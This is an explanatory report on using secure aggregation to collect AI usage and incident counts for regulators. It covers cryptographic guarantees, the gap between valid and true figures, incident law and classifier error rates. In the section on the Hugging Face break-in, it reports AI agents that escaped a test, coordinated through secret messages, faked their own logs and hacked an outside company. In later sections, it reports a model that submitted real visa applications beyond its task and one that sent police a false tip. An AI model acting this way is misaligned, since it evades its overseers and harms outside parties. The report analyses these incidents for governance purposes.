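# Secure aggregation of AI usage and incident figures for regulators: what the protocols guarantee and what they leave unverified

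## What secure aggregation would do for a regulator

Secure aggregation lets several parties add up figures that they want to keep private. They run a cryptographic protocol together, and at the end one party learns the total and, under stated assumptions about whom to trust, nothing else about the figures. It is a form of secure multiparty computation, in which parties can compute any function they agree on, and sums are among the easier functions to compute this way. Andrew Yao opened the field in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. The field remained mostly theoretical for more than twenty years because the computers had to exchange too many messages. The UN's *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) dates the first large practical use to a Danish auction in January 2008.

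Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) could use secure aggregation for two kinds of figures from labs, the companies that develop and operate the most capable "frontier" models. A usage figure measures how much people use those models and for what, such as the number of conversations, users or requests of one kind. An incident count is the number of events in a period that meet an agreed definition of harm, misuse or model misbehaviour.

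### Why governments want the figures

Tests before release show what a model can do, but not how people will use it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) therefore argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should also collect data after release, and they list how each kind would be useful. Volume of use by industry would show whether a critical sector depends on one or two models. Counts by purpose might reveal that recruiters at many companies screen applicants with the same system, in which case the same bias would affect an applicant at each company. The numbers of requests refused by models and accounts closed by labs would give some measure of misuse and of how well the safeguards catch it.

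Incident counts are far more useful alongside usage figures. Fifty incidents in a million conversations and fifty in a billion call for different responses, and if the count doubles while use triples, the incident rate has fallen. Stein and colleagues also point to precedents in medicine and transport. The US Food and Drug Administration links individual doctors' observations to a drug's effects on the whole population, and can then add a warning or take the drug off the market. Boards that investigate transport accidents have helped cut deaths sharply, but only in high-income countries, so counting incidents is evidently not enough to prevent them.

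Governments have little incident data on AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, the lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how consistently AI labs follow their safety practices or how well those practices reduce risk. The European Union and California have begun to require some incident reports, but the rules were too new for the experts to assess their effect.

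The information labs volunteer is hard to check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that people outside a lab often cannot tell whether its conduct matches its stated principles. They wanted labs to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood others can weigh with evidence and argument. They also recommended that labs share more about incidents. An incident count is falsifiable in this sense, at least for the very few people who can look at what the lab's models did.

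### Why labs and users hold the data back

Users have good reason to object to a regulator demanding their conversations and doing its own count, though this would be the simplest remedy. They expect privacy and type personal details into their prompts, as Stein and colleagues note. Many would object more to sharing their conversations with the state than with most other recipients. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta already publish reports on how often governments ask for user data. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) draws on such reports and on the companies' policies to examine when a company may hand a private conversation to the authorities.

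A government can also lose a useful source of statistics by pooling too much data. In the late 1990s Canada kept a large federal database, the Longitudinal Labour Force File, that combined citizens' records from several ministries. People called it the "big brother" database. After a public outcry the government dismantled it, and the research planned on it stopped too (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009, *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*).

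Labs have their own reasons to keep their figures private. Figures by industry or region would show competitors gaps in the market, and attackers could learn from details of misuse. The commercial argument is the weaker of the two. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication might promote healthy competition, and that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments promised companies full confidentiality. A regulator with the legal power to demand five numbers in confidence may not need cryptography to get them. Secure aggregation is more useful where no single authority can compel every lab, or where the numbers come from millions of users' devices.

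### What goes in and what comes out

A secure aggregation protocol has three roles. A source, which may be a user's device, a customer, a cloud provider or a lab, supplies a number. An aggregator is a server that receives the numbers in protected form and helps add them up. The recipient, which for AI would be the regulator, gets the total. The UN handbook gives the example of a national statistics office that needs prices from many retailers to calculate its price statistics, where the retailers do not want competitors to see their prices in bulk.

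The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is drafting a standard for secure aggregation. The October 2026 version, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), describes a system with many sources and exactly two aggregators. The recipient learns the result of applying a function that everyone knows in advance, such as addition, to the sources' numbers. Each source splits its number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each aggregator, so neither can read the number alone. The numbers stay private as long as at least one aggregator is honest, but if the two pool their shares, they can read every source's number.

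Other designs need no second aggregator. *Efficient Private Statistics with Succinct Sketches* (Melis, Danezis and De Cristofaro, 2015) describes a system built so that the BBC could recommend iPlayer programmes without tracking viewers. Each viewer's browser masks its figures before sending them, and the masks cancel out when the BBC adds all the figures together. The BBC learns how many people watched a given pair of programmes but not who they were.

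In every design, the total itself reveals something about the labs' numbers. If only two labs took part, each could subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. Lindell and Pinkas make clear that this is consistent with the protocol's guarantee, which is to hide only what the parties cannot work out from the result they agreed to publish. Geoghegan and colleagues want a large number of sources for this reason, which five labs would not provide.

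### Five labs and one false report

In this invented example, five labs, A to E, agree to report how many incidents of one type they had in a quarter. Together they handled 4 billion conversations that quarter, 1.5 billion of them at Lab C. Four labs submit their true counts, but Lab C had 31 incidents and submits 11.

| Lab | Incidents that happened | Number the lab puts in |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 |
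| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 31 | 11 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 34 |

The regulator receives a total of 34 incidents, or 8.5 per billion across the 4 billion conversations, when the real rate was 13.5. Lab C's own rate was about 20.7 per billion, more than twice the combined rate of 9.2 for the other four labs. This is probably the most important fact in the table for anyone who wants fewer incidents. The regulator would not have seen it even if Lab C had been honest, because the regulator asked only for a total.

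The total of 34 doesn't look wrong. Open reporting would not have given Lab C away at a glance either. With 37.5% of the conversations and 11 of the 34 reported incidents, or 32%, it would have looked slightly better than average. But a regulator who saw the 11 could have asked Lab C about it or compared it with the lab's figure for the previous quarter. On the other hand, secrecy gives Lab C less reason to lie than a public league table would, because nobody can see a figure of 31 and blame the lab for it.

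### Private, valid and true

One might want the submitted figures to have three distinct properties: privacy, meaning that only the source can read them; validity, meaning that they have the agreed form; and truth, meaning that they match what happened.

Checking validity requires a special method, because an aggregator that holds only a random-looking share of a number cannot tell whether the number is 11 or minus 3 million. The usual solution is a validity proof, which shows that a hidden number has the agreed form and reveals nothing else about it. If the five labs have agreed to report whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, Lab C's 11 passes, and its 31 would have passed too.

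Geoghegan and colleagues distinguish valid reports from true ones. In their example, a user spends 30 seconds on a task and reports 60. A proof can show that the reported figure is between 0 and 60 seconds, which rules out a million seconds or minus 20, but it cannot show whether 60 is correct. They say any measurement system has this problem, and they do not try to solve it in their protocol.

Secure aggregation does not check whether the submitted numbers are true. This limit applies to the whole family of protocols, not just one draft standard, because it follows from how cryptographers define security. Lindell and Pinkas explain the definition by comparing a real protocol with an imaginary one, in which every party privately gives its number to an incorruptible helper who computes the agreed function and returns the result. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm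 in it than in the imaginary one, where a dishonest party can only choose which number to submit. If Lab C submits a false figure of 11, the helper adds 12, 7, 11, 0 and 4 and announces 34. A better protocol of the same kind would not fix this, because it would only come closer to matching the helper, who also accepts the false figure. Only evidence that does not depend on Lab C's word could change the outcome.

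"Correct" can mean two things here. Lindell and Pinkas call a result "correct" when the protocol computed it properly from the numbers it received, and 34 meets that definition. Geoghegan and colleagues use "correctness" to mean that a number matches the world, which 34 does not. The difference is easy to miss in many of the field's standard examples. A vote records a choice and a sealed bid records an offer, so unlike an incident count, neither reports a fact that it could misstate.

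### Structured transparency, and what a signature proves

A broader framework helps show which protections a reporting system has and which it lacks. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "structured transparency" for letting people use information for an agreed purpose without opening it to misuse. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applied the framework to AI, dividing the problem into five parts and using a mailed letter as the example.

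| Part | In a letter | With the five labs |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The aggregators add the counts without being able to read them |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the text | The regulator cannot work back from the total to one lab's count |
| Input verification | The signature | The regulator can check that each number came from one of the five labs and belongs to this quarter |
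| Output verification | The wax seal | The regulator can check that the aggregators did the agreed sum |
| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Nobody can change who learns what unless those with a stake agree |

Input verification, which of the five sounds most like a remedy for Lab C's lie, is narrower than its name suggests. Bluemke and colleagues define it as letting a recipient confirm that information comes from a source it trusts or has some specific attribute, such as a date within a certain range. Trask and colleagues compare it to signing a document, which shows that the signer approved the contents. Lab C did approve the contents, so its signature would prove only that the 11 is Lab C's own number and that nobody altered it on the way.

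Both papers use the example of a driver's licence. A barman who checks a customer's age by looking at the card also sees the name and address. With cryptography, the customer can prove that he is over the legal age and reveal nothing more. The barman can trust the proof because a licensing office with no stake in the sale recorded the date of birth beforehand. Lab C cannot prove its incident count in the same way, because it counted the incidents, recorded the number and signed it itself, and no independent office had put the figure on record.

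A proposal by Bluemke and colleagues for pooling reports of AI accidents also couldn't guarantee that the reports are true. Twitter had filled with screenshots of strange behaviour by Microsoft's Bing Chat, some of them doctored. The proposal would let people report such behaviour anonymously while proving, for instance, that they work at a particular institution. That would keep out many pranksters, but a verified employee could still submit a doctored screenshot.

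How much this matters depends on whether the sources have a reason to cheat. For household electricity meters, Trask and colleagues thought input verification was probably unnecessary, since nobody had an incentive to corrupt the data. Labs reporting on their own failures are in a different position. Stein and colleagues warn that having to report misuse may give a lab an incentive to detect less of it. That would be harder to catch than a false report, because the lab's own records would also show the lower number.

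Lab C's count of 11 incidents can meet every condition in the table and still leave out 20. Before relying on the total, a regulator needs to know which step, if any, would reveal the missing incidents, from the definition of an incident to the penalty for a false count.

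## Defining the figure and counting it inside the lab

Before a lab can put a number into a protocol, someone has to decide what to count, and the lab has to find those events. Several governments have written definitions of an AI incident into law. Most of these governments ask for a written report on each incident, and very few ask for a count.

### What labs must already report

California has had a reporting law for frontier models since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The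 short report to the office gives the date, a plain description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. State officials therefore read every report in full and then do the counting themselves. This aggregation hides a lab's incidents from the public and its competitors but not from the state. Secure aggregation would add little here unless the aim were also to hide individual reports from the office.

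New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours to report one, starting no later than when the lab has enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred. The state's aggregated reports begin in 2028. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial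 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour limit and requires an aggregated report by 2029.

The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of harms. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, have had to report such incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other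 harms.

European law also uses counts of users. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing a systemic risk, it may consider the model's number of registered users, and it presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is already presumed to belong in this category, so user numbers matter mainly for smaller models that become popular. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months, and those with 45 million or more can face stricter rules. OpenAI reported about 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the six months to September, counting only users of ChatGPT's search feature.

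The nearest thing to a yearly incident count is in another California law, SB 243, on companion chatbots. The law has been in force since January 2026, and from July 2027 operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times in the previous year they referred a user to a crisis service. That count may differ a lot from the number of users in danger, because an operator whose chatbot missed every suicidal user would report zero referrals.

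In mid-September 2026, AI companies in the United States had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous incidents, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Listed companies had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, but a lab that saw alarming behaviour in testing might have had no clear obligation. On October 9 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The statement did not define an incident. It also did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose one, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force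 starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force started work a few days later with a 120-day deadline and assigned a senior Pentagon official to design the reporting process.

| Rule | What the authority receives | Form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents; risk from internal use | Single reports; quarterly summaries | In force; state's aggregated reports begin in January 2027 |
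| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | Single reports; quarterly summaries | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois act | The same | Single reports; quarterly summaries | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Single reports | In force |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Average monthly users | Count every six months | In force |
| SB 243 (California) | Referrals to crisis services | Yearly count | In force; first count due July 2027 |
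| US federal statement | "Incidents involving their models" | Process under design in October | Announced, with no stated penalty |

None of the three state laws requires labs to report how many conversations they handled in the period. A state could learn that Lab C had 31 incidents without being able to calculate its rate of 20.7 incidents per billion conversations.

### The Hugging Face break-in

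In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, had escaped from an internal test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified at an August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

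A critical safety incident under SB 53 is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
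- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on that scale from the break-in, so deception is the only remaining ground for counting it. The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. But they were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and the law has an exception for tests. One could argue that the exception doesn't apply because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Someone would still have to judge whether the episode showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The agency's spokesperson said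 more generally that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable reading, but a careful lawyer could probably defend the view that the law covers this one.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, so the break-in adds one to Europe's count, though nothing to California's. The AI Act's own definition doesn't obviously cover a break-in that hurt nobody and left critical infrastructure running, but the code of practice names serious cybersecurity breaches, which may be why OpenAI reported it.

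Differences in wording can change the count even within one law. California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for reporting and once for whistleblower protection. A theft of model weights that results only in lost property is an incident under the whistleblower definition but not under the reporting one.

A loose definition of an incident produces a very different number from a strict one. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reports that labs were examining "tens of thousands" of security incidents in September 2026. Nobody could write that many reports carefully, and most of the events were presumably minor. A strict definition makes a count of zero hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California assembly's privacy committee, said that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident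 report when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. If the state's first aggregated report contains no incidents, it will look the same whether every lab complied or none did.

GovAI recommends extending the duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would cover cases like the break-in and make the totals more useful as statistics. A yearly count that moves between zero and two shows no trend, and with so few labs, readers could easily guess whose incidents they were.

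### What counts as one incident, and when it happened

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published in October 2026. The guidance has a definition better suited to counting model misbehaviour. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator put in place to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Such an event counts even if it affects no one outside the lab, but not if the main cause was an attacker's hidden instructions. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

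Even a good definition leaves open what to count as one incident. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had been told to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It sent 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. A lab could count these as 20 incidents, one for each application, as two, one for May and one for August, or as one, because a single fault probably explains them all. Under SB 53 the count would very likely be zero, since nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in, which had 700 attacking agents and one victim, raises the same problem on a larger scale.

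The quarter in which an incident is counted also depends on which date is used. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July. Hoefer notes that Anthropic detected it in late September and that the police heard in early October. The tip belongs to the third quarter if labs count incidents by when they happened or were found, and to the fourth if they count them by when they were reported. The visa application from May is a bigger problem, because the second quarter was long over when Anthropic discovered it.

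SB 53 lets a lab file an amended report to cover late discoveries. Under secure aggregation, an amendment can reveal information about a single lab. Suppose the regulator already holds a total of 34, Lab C alone corrects its figure from 11 to 31, and the aggregators run the sum again. The new total is 54, so the regulator can tell that some lab's count rose by 20. If it can also see which lab resubmitted, it knows the increase was Lab C's. Counting late discoveries in the quarter when the lab finds them would avoid this, but a lab that had just improved its detection would then seem to have had a bad quarter.

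### From logs to a count

Suppose the five labs agree to define an incident as an event in which a model, without instruction, gets past an access control on a computer system outside the lab. Each system the model enters counts once per conversation, by the date of entry, and tasks that agents carry out for customers count as conversations. Lab C has to find its 31 incidents among 1.5 billion conversations.

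The count starts with logs of what users typed, what the model wrote and what actions it took through other software. These logs are rarely complete. Labs offer some business customers contracts under which the lab keeps no record of the content, so nobody can search those conversations later. Agents can also tamper with the logs, as OpenAI's did when they faked parts of theirs. The federal guidance asks labs for tamper-resistant logs, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data labs must preserve.

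No team could read 1.5 billion conversations, so a lab runs a classifier, an automated system (often itself a language model) that gives each conversation a score. Staff choose a threshold and review the conversations that score above it. A lower threshold catches more incidents but wastes more of the reviewers' time. The reviewers then decide whether each flagged event meets the definition, which may require finding out whether the user asked for the break-in or the model did it unprompted.

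The last step is deduplication, which means merging records of the same event. A customer's complaint, a classifier's flag and an engineer's ticket might all concern one break-in. A lab can merge duplicates within its own records, but not across labs. If a customer uses models from Lab A and Lab B together to break into a system, both labs may count the break-in. In open reporting, the regulator would notice two descriptions of the same event. A secure sum contains no descriptions, so the duplicate would go unnoticed and the total would be one too high.

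### What published systems measure

Labs already run systems of this kind on their own data. One is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries, has the model write a title and description for each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. It drops groups that come from too few accounts, and a final check by the model removes descriptions that might still identify someone. In a sample of one million conversations, the largest category was building web and mobile applications, at about 10%.

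To measure the error, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. That is good enough for a usage figure, but it is very weak evidence of how well Clio counts incidents, because the test covered broad topics rather than events that occur once in tens of millions of conversations. The rule that protects privacy by dropping small groups would also tend to drop Lab C's 31 incidents.

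Clio helped Anthropic find mistakes in other classifiers. Anthropic compared Clio's results with the flags from its ordinary safety systems and found harmless conversations among the flagged ones, such as job seekers asking for help with their own CVs and players working out combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. It also found harmful conversations that those systems had missed, including some translation requests.

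Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues built a comparable system with a stricter privacy guarantee, described in *Urania* (2025). It groups conversations using differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the result much. It picks out keywords by similarly protected methods, and a language model writes each group's description from the keywords without seeing the conversations. The researchers compared these descriptions with those from a noise-free version modelled on Clio to see how much of the wording and meaning survived. This tests how well the summaries describe common uses but, like the Clio experiment, yields no false-flag rate for a rare event.

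OpenAI's largest usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), also relied on classifiers, so that no researcher had to read users' messages. The team checked the classifiers against human labels on messages from a public collection of chats. Agreement was fairly good on whether a message was about work, but poor on how satisfied the user was with the answer. The study put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Anthropic, in a 2025 study of emotional support, found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective". These percentages can't be compared directly, because one is a share of messages and the other a share of conversations, and the categories differ. Adding such figures across labs would produce a total with no clear meaning, and a secure sum would not reveal the mismatch.

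In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of something closer to an incident in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly. If its method wrongly marked one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 people, a third of the estimate.

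### Why a good classifier is not enough

Lab C's incidents are far rarer than that. Suppose its classifier wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless conversations. Out of 1.5 billion, that makes 150,000 false flags. If the classifier also catches 28 of the 31 incidents, reviewers have 150,028 conversations to go through, and about one in 5,400 is a real incident.

The general formula for the share of flags that are real is

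*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the proportion of conversations that contain an incident, *r* the proportion of incidents that the classifier catches, and *f* the proportion of harmless conversations that it flags. Here *p* is about 0.00000002. Since that is thousands of times smaller than *f*, the false flags dominate however good *r* is. For false flags merely to equal the true incidents, the classifier could make only one mistake in 48 million harmless conversations. To show with 95% confidence that it was that accurate, Lab C would need to run it on roughly 145 million conversations known to be harmless and see no false flag at all.

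An error rate of 0.01% is optimistic by current standards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters against dangerous requests that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Some of those refusals may have been correct, but at that rate Lab C would get 750,000 flags.

Human review is a practical way to deal with this. At two minutes each, 150,000 flags take 5,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a quarter, which a frontier lab can easily afford. Long agent tasks would take longer to review, perhaps ten times as long. The reviewers' own mistakes are a larger worry. If they wrongly confirm one harmless flag in 1,000, they add 150 false incidents to the 28 real ones, and Lab C reports 178. Requiring two reviewers to agree would almost eliminate the false incidents if their mistakes were independent, but they probably aren't, because both reviewers will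 struggle with the same ambiguous cases.

Missed incidents are harder to measure than false flags because they can be too rare to turn up in a random sample of the conversations that the classifier passed. A random sample of a million of Lab C's conversations would have only about a 2% chance of containing an incident, so finding none would show almost nothing about how many the classifier misses. Labs can instead plant artificial incidents and count how many the classifier catches, but the result applies to real incidents only to the extent that they resemble the ones the testers thought of.

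Usage figures don't have this problem. Suppose 10% of Lab C's conversations are about programming, and a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 10.4% of all conversations. Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct the figure: (10.4 − 1) / (95 − 1) = 0.1, or 10%. The same correction fails for incidents because nobody knows the error rates precisely enough. If the false-flag rate is between 0.009% and 0.011%, the number of false flags is between 135,000 and 165,000, which is too wide a range to recover a count of 31. A regulator can therefore accept a usage figure straight from a classifier with known error rates, but should insist that people confirm each case in an incident count.

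### Three ways to arrive at 11

When Lab C submits 11 instead of 31, there are three possible causes, and the number looks the same in each case.

| Cause | How Lab C gets to 11 | What its records contain |
|---|---|---|
| It lies | Reviewers confirm 31 incidents and the lab submits 11 | 31 confirmed incidents |
| It does not know | Its classifier and reviewers find 11 and miss 20 | 11 confirmed incidents, and 20 more in conversations nobody has read |
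| It counts something else | One fault caused 21 of the break-ins, so the lab counts those as one and adds the other 10 | 31 events grouped into 11 cases |

If Lab C is lying, an inspector who compares its submission with its records will find the difference, as long as the records are intact. If the lab missed 20 incidents, the inspector would find nothing wrong, because the submission and the records would agree. The regulator would then need evidence from elsewhere, such as a report from one of the companies whose systems the model entered. If Lab C has grouped its events, the problem is easier to fix with a more exact definition, worked examples of hard cases like the visa applications, and a test in which all five labs count the same set of invented events and compare answers.

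The causes can overlap. A lab that would rather not know about incidents can raise its classifier's threshold, hire fewer reviewers or look at a shorter period, and then honestly report what it found. OpenAI's outside investigators, for instance, covered the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May, as Mission Local reported. A penalty for false reports would do little to prevent this and might encourage it, since a lab can't be accused of hiding an incident it never found.

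The regulator could partly fix this by asking each lab for five counts: conversations handled, conversations scanned, flags raised, flags reviewed by staff, and incidents confirmed. The protocol can add up each count separately. If the labs had scanned only a tenth of their 4 billion conversations, the regulator would know that a total of 34 incidents was probably far too low. Lab C could make up these figures too, but it would have to keep more numbers consistent with its logs in case an inspector checked them.

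## Deciding who supplies the numbers, who adds them and who sees the total

Reports of Lab C's 31 incidents could come from the companies whose systems the model entered, the customers who set the agents to work, the cloud provider that hosted the model, or Lab C itself. The scheme's operator has to choose among such sources first, because the choice determines who secure aggregation can hide the figures from and whether anyone but the lab can influence them.

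### Four possible sources

| Source | What the lab already sees | What secure aggregation hides | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' devices | The conversations, unless the model runs on the device | Each user's figures, from the lab, the aggregators and the regulator | Facts that only the device holds |
| Business customers or cloud providers | Often less than the source sees | Each source's figures, from the lab, from rivals and from the regulator | Figures that these companies would otherwise withhold |
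| Several labs | Each lab sees only its own data | Each lab's figure, from the other labs and the regulator | Some privacy, though not much with five labs |
| One lab alone | Everything that goes into the number | Nothing | Nothing |

Engineers designed most of these protocols for users' devices. With AI, having devices report usage often adds little privacy, because the conversations have already gone to the lab's servers. Lab C, for example, already knows how many questions a phone's owner asked its model. Devices are more useful for reporting facts that no lab can see, such as how often people use models that run entirely on their own laptops. They could also count a person with three accounts once, when five labs adding up their users would count that person three times.

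Device reports have two weaknesses. If the lab's own app does the counting, the lab still controls the number. Devices would also miss agents that run on servers, which are the most likely cause of the break-ins that the five labs are counting. Reports also need careful timing because, as Geoghegan and colleagues warn, an aggregator can see the network address a report comes from. If phones reported only after a sensitive event, the report's arrival would reveal the event. They suggest that devices report at regular intervals whatever the value, so most phones would send a zero.

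A lab's business customers know things the lab doesn't. A hospital can find out whether a model's wrong answer harmed a patient, even if its contract forbids the lab to keep records. The hospital would rather not tell its rivals or the regulator, but it might be more willing to report through secure aggregation. There are thousands of such customers, enough for a total to hide any one customer's figure. Cloud providers know how much computing their customers use to run models, but there are only a few large providers, so a total would hide each one's figure less well.

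The cryptography achieves nothing when only one lab reports. If Lab C sends its 11 through two aggregators, the regulator receives 11, just as it would by email. Lab C could treat its data centres as separate sources, so that the regulator saw their total without the breakdown, but Lab C runs all of them and can enter any figures it likes. It could truthfully advertise this as cryptographically secure reporting, and the regulator would have no more assurance than a press release gives. Privacy techniques inside a single lab can still keep its staff from reading users' conversations, which benefits the users but does not provide a check on the lab.

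### Five sources are too few to hide in

Labs reporting together do have something to hide from one another. Suppose for the moment that all five are honest and the regulator publishes the total of 54. Lab A subtracts its own 12 and learns that the other four had 42 between them. That isn't very informative, although it does tell Lab A that no competitor had more than 42. If Labs A, B, D and E pool their figures, they get 12 + 7 + 0 + 4 = 23, and 54 − 23 leaves exactly 31 for Lab C. In general, when *k* of *n* labs pool their figures, they learn the sum of the other *n* − *k*, and when *k* is *n* − 1 that sum is one lab's number. (Had Lab C submitted 11, the others would have worked out 11.)

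Four of the labs might unintentionally expose the fifth's count if each published its own to look open. A regulator that receives four labs' incident counts under another law could also subtract them from the total to find the fifth's. If the total is zero, everyone who sees it learns that every lab's count is zero.

Each further statistic makes this worse. Suppose the regulator also publishes how many labs fall into each of five bands: one lab had no incidents, one had 1 to 5, one 6 to 10, one 11 to 20, and one more than 20. Lab A knows that it is the one in the 11 to 20 band and that the other four labs had the remaining 42 incidents between them. The top lab must therefore have had at least 42 − 5 − 10 = 27 incidents and at most 42 − 1 − 6 = 35. Lab A would probably guess that this was Lab C, which handles the most conversations.

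Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* (2024) automated this kind of reasoning for SCRAM, a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lets companies pool figures on cyberattacks. Magrefty treated SCRAM's published totals as constraints in a linear program, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values that fit a set of equations and limits. This showed that the totals SCRAM was designed to publish revealed sensitive information about individual companies, even though its encryption had worked as intended.

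The draft internet standard deals with this through a minimum batch size, the smallest number of reports that the aggregators will add up. Geoghegan and colleagues leave the number to each deployment but advise aggregators to refuse a trivially insecure one, such as one report. If only five labs report, the minimum can't be higher than five, and at five a single late lab would hold up the total.

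Adding random noise to the total would make the subtraction less accurate, but even modest noise would distort a total as small as 54. A simpler defence is to show the total only to the regulator. No lab could then do the subtraction without the regulator's help, but the public wouldn't see the total either.

### Who should run the servers

In the two-aggregator design, the labs' numbers stay private as long as at least one aggregator is honest. But the regulator has to trust both to get a correct total because, as Geoghegan and colleagues point out, a dishonest aggregator can change the result by any amount.

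This suggests that the regulator should run one aggregator itself. The protocol is designed to keep the numbers private even if the same attacker controls one aggregator and receives the result. The labs could then choose who runs the other, perhaps a university or an audit firm, subject to the regulator's veto. An industry association would be a poor choice because its members would benefit from a lower total.

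If both aggregators stored unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company could reconstruct the numbers, so Geoghegan and colleagues advise against common dependencies of this kind. The risk is greater than usual for AI because Google and Microsoft both sell cloud services and develop models, so a lab's rival might be hosting both shares of its incident count.

### What happened when organisations pooled sensitive figures

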